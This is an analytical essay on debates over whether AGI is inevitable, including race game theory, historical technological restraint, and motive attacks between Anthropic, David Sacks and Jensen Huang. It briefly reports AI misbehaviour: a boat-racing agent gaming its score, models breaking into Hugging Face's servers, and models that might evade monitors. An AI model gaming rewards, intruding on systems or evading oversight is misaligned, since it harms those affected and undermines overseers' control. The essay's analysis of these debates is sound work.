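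The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts the obvious objection that growth in any technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new technology takes over each time, so the total keeps growing exponentially. The dates in forecasts of this kind have often been wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal output, predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasts that growth will flatten can also be wrong. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in 2005 and got a ceiling of about 72 percent. Internet use in the United States is now around 92 percent.

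Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that anyone who thinks AGI will soon transform society has to accept that intelligence does not depend on biology, that the distant past is a fair guide to the future, and that innovations will keep arriving faster than the obstacles to them. Calling that transformation inevitable requires certainty about all three. Someone who is 90 percent confident of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73 percent confident that all three are true.

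The suggestion that questions about what AI will be able to do may never have scientific answers goes too far. One example cited is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 argument that AI will not outperform people at tasks where good information about the desired outcome is lacking, because there it can only learn from what people do. Researchers can test that claim. Anthropic took 129 moments when its own researchers, working on open-ended problems, had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the result does not show that the model has better judgement overall, but it does show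 that evidence can bear on the question.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point develops Vinge's remark about being first. Competitors who believe that AGI is coming have a strong reason to reach it before the others, so they fund the work that produces it. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They do not measure this effect, which would be hard to do. Sam Altman is a suggestive case, though. In 2021 he called the future that exponential progress would bring "unstoppable". In July 2026, according to Axios, he said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI down, which would be pointless if that future were unstoppable.

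### Who gains from saying it

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the belief that AGI is inevitable as a sales pitch. According to the report, talk of AGI gives the industry a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company does not build it, another will. In its account, this keeps money flowing into data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems already affecting their citizens.

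The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise that large can outweigh any present drawback. Its example is former Google head Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use. He argued that people are not organised well enough to solve climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Schmidt gives no reason for treating political failure as certain but technical success as likely.

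AI Now's best historical evidence is the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s. The program promised general advances in AI but failed to meet its own goals, despite the money, military backing and American fears of Japanese competition.

The rest of AI Now's case is weaker. Companies' financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it against the evidence, but does not show that it is false. AI Now also relies on a survey of nearly 500 researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved enormously since then, and the institute's description of them as shallow no longer describes them well. Its argument did not need that description, because a government can set rules for AI in hospitals whether or not AGI is on the way.

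A stronger argument comes from the AI Now Institute's history of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Companies seldom work to stop a law that they expect to make no difference. They may have feared only the paperwork, but even then the law would have changed what they did.

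### The best case for inevitability

The argument that a dangerous AI system will inevitably be built is strongest when it rests on the number of organisations able to build one, rather than on destiny. Suppose three organisations could build such a system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all three refrain for five years is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. With 20 organisations, it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or less than 1 percent.

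Falling costs increase the number of builders. Within a few months, anybody can download a model that roughly matches one only the richest companies could train. Restrictions are also hard to enforce. If someone starts to build a nuclear power station, the neighbours will notice. But as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out, a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

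Money adds to the pressure because, according to Axios, about a third of American wealth is in shares whose price depends on expectations about AI. Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes that as an extremely complex form of arms control. The people who would have to stop seem to share the worry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories of a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

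But the calculation assumes that each organisation decides independently, when in fact organisations watch one another and depend on the same suppliers and laws. A treaty, a limit on chips or a scare that affected them all could make every organisation less likely to go ahead. If each one's yearly chance of going ahead fell to 0.1 percent, there would be about a 90 percent chance that all 20 would refrain for five years. So the argument gives good reason to think that one company's restraint will achieve little, but it does not show that the joint restraint the signatories were asking for would fail.

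### Two laboratories

A small example shows when talk of inevitability can cause a race. Two labs must each decide whether to hold back a powerful model for more safety work or race to release it, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to Lab A, and Lab B faces the same choice.

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 8 | 0 |
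| **Lab A races** | 6 | 3 |

Let *p* be Lab A's estimate of the chance that Lab B will hold back. Holding back is worth 8*p* on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Holding back is better when 8*p* is greater than 3 + 3*p*, which means *p* is above 0.6.

Suppose two AI laboratories each receive 8 if both hold back and 3 if both race, while a laboratory that races alone receives 6 and the other receives 0. If each is 70 percent sure the other will hold back, holding back has an expected value of 5.6 and racing 5.1, so both hold back. Then someone they both respect announces that nobody in the industry will ever stop, and each lowers its estimate to 50 percent. Holding back is now worth 4 and racing 4.5, so both race and each receives 3 instead of 8. The announcement caused the race without any change in the technology, the market or the danger, yet the speaker can cite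 the race as proof of having been right.

The result depends on the payoff of 6 for racing against a laboratory that holds back. If that payoff is 10 instead, racing is worth 3 + 7*p*, which is more than 8*p* for every possible value of *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the real situation. Each laboratory races even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so reassurance is useless and talk of inevitability does no extra harm. Only a change in the payoffs will help, and enforcement is the obvious way to change them. A penalty of more than 3 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the other laboratory does. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be more than 6.

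Which payoffs are more realistic depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. Grace illustrates this with her own game, in which a player loses one unit by building AI, a lone builder takes ten units from the rival, and there is some chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten. With these payoffs, a player should build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between those thresholds, it should do whatever the other player does.

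Grace invented the figures for illustration, and ten units is a very small loss to assign to extinction. If the loss is 1,000 units, the risk at which a player should stop racing and start copying drops from 45 percent to just under 1 percent, while the upper limit stays at 90. Most estimates of extinction risk by AI researchers lie between those limits. A laboratory that took the loss that seriously would therefore care a great deal about what it expected its rivals to do, and claims that they will never stop would easily sway it. A laboratory concerned mainly with its share price would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

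In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. It adds that this problem "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. A forecast about competitors was therefore enough to end the promise, much as Fisher and Severini would expect.

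The forecast may have been correct, and Anthropic did not use it as a blanket excuse. The same policy commits the company to following stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so, although Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident. It has thus said what it would do if the facts were different, which most people who appeal to inevitability never do.

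### Technologies that people held back

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, collects exceptions to the claim that every valuable technology arrives as fast as possible. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of the harm it would do to others.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared this would create new diseases, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then adopted.

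This is the closest parallel to the July statement, because the people doing the work themselves warned of a harm that nobody had yet seen. But they were few, many of them depended on public grants, and there was hardly any industry to lose money. The pause lasted well under a year, so it is a precedent for stopping briefly to write rules but a poor one for a long ban.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted for decades without a worldwide treaty. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Rival states can evidently adopt the same limits separately, which counts against the assumption that China would never accept limits on anything. The comparison with AI fails on financial incentives, because a cloned child would take about 20 years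 to repay anyone, while an AI company can start selling a new model within weeks.

Biological weapons, like an AI system that nobody can control, can harm the side that releases them. Most governments kept to the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but it provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret. AI Impacts treats this as the best example of a government doing what others condemn because it thinks it can get away with it. Grace also wonders whether the weapons were much use. If they were not, giving them up was easier than giving up AI would be. The Soviet case shows how a government could secretly break an AI agreement that lacked inspections. Inspections would be easier if powerful AI continues to need large buildings full of specialised chips.

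The sums at stake in geoengineering and nuclear power are closer to those in AI. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet artificially could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer of them, which gave engineers less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, so the effect of the rules grew over time.

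These figures may exaggerate the temptation. Most of the benefit of a cooler planet or cleaner air would go to the public, and AI Impacts cannot say whether any one company or government was giving up closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. It calls this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. AI companies can keep much more of what they earn. Social disapproval can also weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

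Restraint can also be a mistake. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is further evidence that policy can hold back a valuable technology, and a reason to choose carefully which technologies to restrict. A country that relaxes its rules doesn't always come out ahead. Russia and China approved COVID vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that those vaccines were less effective, because the best medical research was still in the West.

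AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so its list can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. But one good case is enough to refute the claim that whatever is possible and profitable will be built at full speed. How encouraging the cases are for AI depends on how many violations the world could survive. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of power stations, so a policy that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. If one sufficiently powerful AI system could threaten everyone, a policy that stopped most such systems would not be enough.

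## Attacks on an opponent's mind or motives

Some common replies address the speaker rather than AI, unlike appeals to inevitability or predictions that a rule will backfire. *Pathologizing* explains an opponent's view as fear, delusion, denial or cult membership, and a *motive attack* rejects a claim because of what its author stands to gain. Both take less work than evaluating the claim. For example, it is much easier to find out who pays a researcher than to check the research.

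### Bulverism

In the 1940s the British writer C. S. Lewis coined the word *Bulverism* for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he became so silly. *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) retells Lewis's story of Ezekiel Bulver, Bulverism's imaginary founder. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother tells his father that he only says so because he is a man, and Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anybody.

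Lewis also gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. A doubter may suspect wishful thinking, but has to check the sum, because studying the man's psychology will never show how much money he has. If the sum is wrong, the wish may then explain the mistake. Lewis accepted psychological explanations of a belief, but only after it had been refuted.

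His rule works because the doubter can see the accounts. If the man instead asks for a loan, saying he is rich but showing no accounts, the lender cannot check his figures and has good reason to ask whether he has lied to other lenders. Much of what the public hears about AI is similarly hard to check, because companies report what their unreleased models did in tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

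### When the speaker's interests count

Logicians call an attack on the speaker an *ad hominem* argument (Latin for "to the person"), and textbooks often list it as a fallacy. The philosophers Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, think that is too simple. In one example, Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that action would cost too much, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider Bob's reply a good argument, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about the job, because it gives listeners a reason to doubt that she is weighing the evidence openly and leaves her to show that she is.

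Bob is wrong if he treats Wilma's job as conclusive. He would make a worse mistake by saying that nobody should ever believe anyone from the coal industry. Krabbe and Walton call that *poisoning the well* and count it as a fallacy in any discussion meant to settle a question, because Bob would not consider anything Wilma said.

*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions for judging such attacks. The two that matter most for AI are whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic concludes only that the speaker deserves less trust or that the claim is false. In Walton's example, a parent who smokes tells her child not to. The child can fairly doubt her sincerity, but if she produces a picture of a diseased lung, her own habit has no bearing on what the picture shows.

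When a claim does depend on trust, a rough calculation shows how much the speaker's motive should count. Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw, and then somebody announces that it does. The reader should multiply the odds, 1 to 9, by the probability that this speaker would say so if the flaw were real, divided by the probability that they would say so if it were not. The figures below are invented.

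| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the flaw is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn regardless | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Gains from the publicity | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Loses money by warning | 30% | 1% | 77% |

A motive attack here can at most return the reader to 10 percent. Showing that a company would have issued the warning anyway removes the warning as evidence, but it does not show that the model is safer than the reader thought before. People who say "they would say that, wouldn't they" often go on to conclude that there is no danger, but the calculation does not support that conclusion. The bottom row shows why courts and historians pay special attention to *statements against interest*, which are statements that harm the speaker's own interests.

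Krabbe and Walton also describe a trap that the argumentation scholar Peter Houtlosser pointed out. If Wilma, who works in the coal industry, says acid rain is a minor problem, critics can say she is paid by that industry. If she says it is serious, they can call her a hypocrite for working there. Anthropic's executives face the same trap. When they say AI is dangerous, critics accuse them of wanting rules that hurt competitors, or ask why they build it. If they said it was safe, critics would reply that they sell it. Because these attacks work equally well against either statement, they cannot help anyone decide which one is true.

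Wilma can respond by citing an investigation by an independent agency, or by admitting that her company contributes to the problem and explaining that she is on the board to do something about it. Anthropic usually defends itself in the second way, which still requires listeners to trust its good intentions, so citing independent investigations would serve it better.

### Sacks, Clark and regulatory capture

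On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "true creatures". He said he was "deeply afraid" and urged the public to force companies like his to release more data.

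David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He added on X, according to Gizmodo, that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard. His reply was polite but did not address whether Anthropic would profit from the rules it wanted.

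Companies can profit from regulation. If a safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year, a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate at the time, would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay a quarter. The large company might willingly pay its share if the law drove the startup out of business.

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, gave a more useful answer than Clark's. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The startup in the example would have no compliance costs under SB 53, so the law would be a poor way to crush startups.

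Sacks had a better argument than SB 53 suggests, though, because he was complaining about state rules in general. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House supported the ban because it feared 50 different sets of rules. Anthropic's opposition helped leave states free to pass other laws, which may not exempt small companies. But the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, so it is hard to hold one company "principally responsible".

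The exemption doesn't cover Anthropic's larger competitors. Anthropic has already published a safety policy, so a law requiring one would burden it less than a more careless rival. But a company that sincerely feared AI would want the same law, so evidence about Anthropic's motives has to come from cases where safety and profit conflict.

There are a few such cases, and they do not all favour Anthropic. Amodei says that the company gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to firms under Chinese control. But in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, when competition made the promise expensive. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of "weighing corporate BS" that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This reporter's judgement of character is also testimony, but Albergotti does not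 have Sacks's political stake or Clark's financial one.

Supporters also had interests of their own. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) notes that his firm had invested in it. The investment was relevant because Hoffman was vouching for the company and readers had to rely on his credibility. 404 Media quotes Sacks's reply, which called Hoffman a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump and ended, "All we needed to know." Sacks attacked Hoffman's politics instead of mentioning the investment, which was a stronger reason to discount the praise.

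None of this addresses most of what Clark had said in Berkeley. Readers can assess some of his claims without trusting him. He described a 2016 experiment in which an AI agent learning to play a boat-racing game discovered that it could score more by circling and hitting the same targets. It kept doing that, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. Clark and Amodei published a video at the time, so anyone can watch it and then dispute his further claim that today's language models have essentially the same problem.

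Other claims need some trust. Clark said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes acted as if it knew it was a machine. Anthropic measured that itself, but customers could use the model and look for the same behaviour. The only evidence that Clark phoned Amodei to say "I am worried that you continue to be right" is his own word, so Sacks's point about motive applies fully to that claim, though it is also the least important.

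### The argument in 2026

Sacks repeated the accusation on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026, after he had left his government post. In the same exchange, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If Amodei had said that, it would be evidence that he wanted to dominate. But Baker named no source, and Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

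Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He thought that whether a rule leads to capture or protects ordinary people depends on what it contains. Kahn likewise uses restaurants to argue that regulation can favour large companies to some degree and still be worth having. Big chains can absorb the cost of food safety rules more easily than a family café can, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules.

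Amodei's exemptions do not settle every case. In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American ones, and dozens of companies signed an appeal urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him saying he had "never advocated" a ban. Free models threaten a company that sells closed ones, so it was reasonable to suspect a commercial motive. The signatories had interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. But Google and OpenAI signed, and they also make their money from closed models, though both publish some open ones. A commercial interest in closed models is therefore not enough to explain why Anthropic did not sign.

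People who want regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A suspicious reader can follow that advice by examining the drafts and lobbying records, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

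In September, Sacks told both companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability to discipline developers, with no system of government approval. This is a fairer challenge than his first post, because a company that slows down at its own expense gives evidence that it believes its warnings. OpenAI had recently done so after its models broke into Hugging Face. It paused part of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in mid-August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. But a company that doesn't slow down may still believe its warnings, because if it expects rivals to carry on, stopping alone costs it money and does little for safety.

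The same month, Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." This is pathologizing, and it needs different evidence from the charge of capture, because a schemer knows the danger is exaggerated while someone in a panic believes in it.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks widened the accusation from one company to a movement. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam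 Bankman-Fried. The donors belong to *effective altruism*, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good they can. Some of its members prioritise preventing human extinction.

Funding of this kind matters when people judge a claim by how many organisations support it. In the earlier example, a reader gives a flaw a 10 percent chance, and a warning from a neutral speaker raises the estimate to 50 percent. A second neutral and independent warning raises it to 90 percent. If one donor dictated both warnings, the estimate should stay at 50 percent after the second. More often, donors choose people who already agree with them, so the second warning should raise the estimate to somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. Weiss-Blatt's map is therefore a good reason not to treat hundreds of organisations as hundreds of independent sources.

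It is weak evidence for Sacks's conclusion. Her billion-dollar figure covers efforts "to study or mitigate" the risk, and Roytburg notes that the largest donor, Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, funds technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is different from a publicity campaign. As proof of the campaign's success, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including press freedom. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or compare countries where the donors spent a lot with similar ones where they spent little.

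Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, offered another way to check whether billionaires' money had manufactured public distrust of AI. If it had, the public should fear extinction, but he told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires promote. He added that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

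Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Silicon Valley companies had also spent heavily, putting more than $100 million into new political groups promoting AI before the 2026 elections. Anyone who thinks funding refutes a position would have to reject both sides' positions.

### Huang on other people's intentions

In January 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the *No Priors* podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He said no company should ask governments for more AI regulation. TechSpot quotes him as saying of those who do, "Their intentions are clearly deeply conflicted." He said they were chief executives, so they were obviously advocating for themselves, and asked why they wanted rules that would "suffocate startups".

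Huang was right that executives advocate for themselves, but the same applies to him. Nvidia's hardware powers the AI industry, and the company had clashed with Anthropic in May 2025 over limits on chip exports to countries such as China. Gizmodo replied that Huang seemed to have an ulterior motive too, his own profits. That is a fair answer to his attack on other people's motives, but it doesn't show that his factual claims are wrong.

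One of Huang's claims was that constant pessimism scares people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. Anthropic's growth is evidence against a broad version of this claim, since it is the company that warns most loudly. Its annual revenue rate reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn summarises. Pessimism could still have reduced spending on safety, but Huang gave no figures for that. He also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

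By September Huang was less careful. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its headline from his remark about the people warning of disaster. The word "must" makes the remark Bulverist, because he infers the motive by assuming that the warning is false. No test could support a probability of exactly zero, so listeners have to take the figure on trust, and it is then fair to ask about Nvidia's interest.

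### Extinction warnings as marketing

Capability skeptics also attack motives, saying that AI companies warn of extinction because a product that could destroy the world sounds worth buying. The idea draws on *criti-hype*, a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that takes a company's exaggerations at face value. Vinsel was not hostile to criticism, and he began the essay by saying that more people than ever were writing about technology's problems and that this was mostly a good thing.

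Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's advertising is astonishingly good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta has a mind-control ray repeats his boast. It is more useful to find out how well the advertisements work than to ask whether Zuckerberg is sincere.

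Vice shifted the emphasis to motive when it applied the idea to AI, with Vinsel as its guest. In the introduction, Vice said that technologies could ruin everyone, or "that's what people tell you when they're selling something." Gizmodo is more certain, saying there is "zero doubt" that the industry uses the threat of large-scale harm as a marketing tactic. Critics also made this charge when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model.

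Good evidence that the warnings are marketing would include sales documents that use the danger as a selling point, customers who say it persuaded them, or warnings that grow louder before each round of fundraising. The strongest evidence against the claim is that people with nothing to sell have issued similar warnings, and that Amodei was discussing the danger before he had a company. Baker, a booster, complained that Amodei's statements had turned the public against AI, fed opposition to data centres and made business harder. If he is right, the warnings are bad marketing for the industry. They could still help one laboratory that wants a reputation for being both powerful and responsible, but skeptics usually make a broader claim than that.

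Vinsel's original question, whether the product does what the seller says, is now easier to answer. Few companies would choose to advertise a new model by having it break into another company's servers. Even if Anthropic's sales staff welcome its warnings, that doesn't change what its models can do.

Some critics call the fear of AI a religion, or effective altruism a cult. Adelstein laughed when asked about this and told Roytburg that he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. But charitable groups can be intolerant of dissent, so his reply does not answer the charge. Evidence of a cult would include members losing jobs or friends for disagreeing, or leaders moving the date of the catastrophe each time it fails to arrive. Either would be a reason for outsiders to give less weight to the number of believers. Safety advocates' estimates of the risk range from 20 percent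 to more than 95, which looks unlike a creed. Even a cult could be right about a model that evades its monitors, so somebody would still have to examine the model.

### Doubt as denial, or as something paid for

Clark's speech also contains the safety advocates' version of the attack. He said that many people "desperately want to believe" that the creatures are only clothes on a chair, and that some were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public of the same. He attributed doubt to wishful thinking and paid persuasion without naming anyone or quoting a doubter's argument.

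The claim about money is at least partly true, given the industry's political spending, but it can be made against either side, as Sacks's billion dollars shows. Spending would be relevant if an expert's reassurance depended on undisclosed payments, which a funding record could show. Denial is harder to establish, because it requires doubters who have seen good evidence, cannot fault it and still refuse to change their minds. Clark's classification makes such people look more common than they are, because he says that technology pessimists think AGI is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, mainly expect AI to spread slowly, and they base their argument on the history of electricity, which wishful thinking does not explain well.

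Clark told his audience that they were "guaranteed to lose" if they believed the creature wasn't real. That is a reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that the creature is real. The warning would be just as stirring if the creature were a pile of clothes. Much of the rest of his speech does offer evidence, including the boat, the test results and a decade in which larger systems kept acquiring new abilities.

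Clark also appealed to his own character, describing himself as a former technology journalist, "wired for skepticism", who had come to his view reluctantly. Such appeals depend on trust, just as attacks on character do. A reluctant convert is a more credible witness than an enthusiast, but a listener who gives weight to Clark's reluctance should also consider that he co-founded a company that has bet billions of dollars on his being right.

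Safety advocates also attack one another. According to Albergotti, Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks Anthropic should not be building AI at all, agreed that its employees are genuinely worried. He objected that their example "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Although he called the company's mission hypocritical, his main point is about its effect on others, and could be true even if everyone at the company had good motives. It would gain support if other developers or their investors cited Anthropic as their reason for going ahead.

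Clark's best answer to the suspicion was in the policy part of his speech. He said people who worry about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and people who worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals should force them to publish details about that problem. Disclosure would let outsiders check more of the companies' claims themselves, as Lewis recommended. It would help most if they could also rerun the tests, since they still have to place some trust in a company that chooses what to publish.

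## What studies of hearings, speeches and interviews found

Reporters pick out accusations that make good stories, so the quarrels over Anthropic and Nvidia are a poor guide to how often people argue that way. Several researchers have looked for better evidence by *coding* texts, which means labeling each passage according to set rules and comparing the labels across speakers or years.

The easiest method is to search for words. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, published by US news sources between 2012 and 2020. They looked for phrases belonging to four storylines: a race between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 2.6 percent of the articles contained any of these phrases. The race was the most common storyline, with 1,702 uses, compared with 480 to 688 for each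 of the others.

Some of this material was press releases rather than journalism. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute them, account for 45 percent of the uses of the gold rush storyline and 30 percent of the uses of the race storyline. Word searches can also misidentify an article's topic or attitude. "Existential risk" was one of the search terms for killer robots, so an article about runaway superintelligence could count as one about weapons. An article that mocked the idea of an AI arms race could count as promoting it.

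### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to look for arguments instead of keywords in the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose interviews usually last two to three hours, from April 2018 to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek each summarised what a guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then split the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. At each step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

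One comparison pairs LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models identified seven points of conflict, four of which depended on the same forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Two others concerned whether well-behaved AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether past success in finding countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

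The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction on the podcast with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Claims about causes made up 40 percent of the roots and forecasts 26 percent, although the two types together supplied only 39 percent of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 19 percent of the roots and claims about values 11 percent.

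In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. The comparison covered only 65 opposing conclusions, so the difference could be due to chance.

These results suggest that evidence could narrow the dispute over extinction. Researchers can already test some claims about causes, such as whether one AI system can reliably catch another misbehaving. Koçak and colleagues worry that the dispute will become a conflict of identity before evidence can narrow it.

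### Religion, status anxiety and denial

The paper also lists the reasons guests gave for their positions on extinction and counts how often each occurs. The table shows the most common reason on each side alongside those that explain or criticise the other side's behaviour.

| Reason | Side | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimists | 14 | 12 |
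| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimists | 10 | 10 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimists | 6 | 6 |
| Fear of doom brings harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | Optimists | 4 | 4 |
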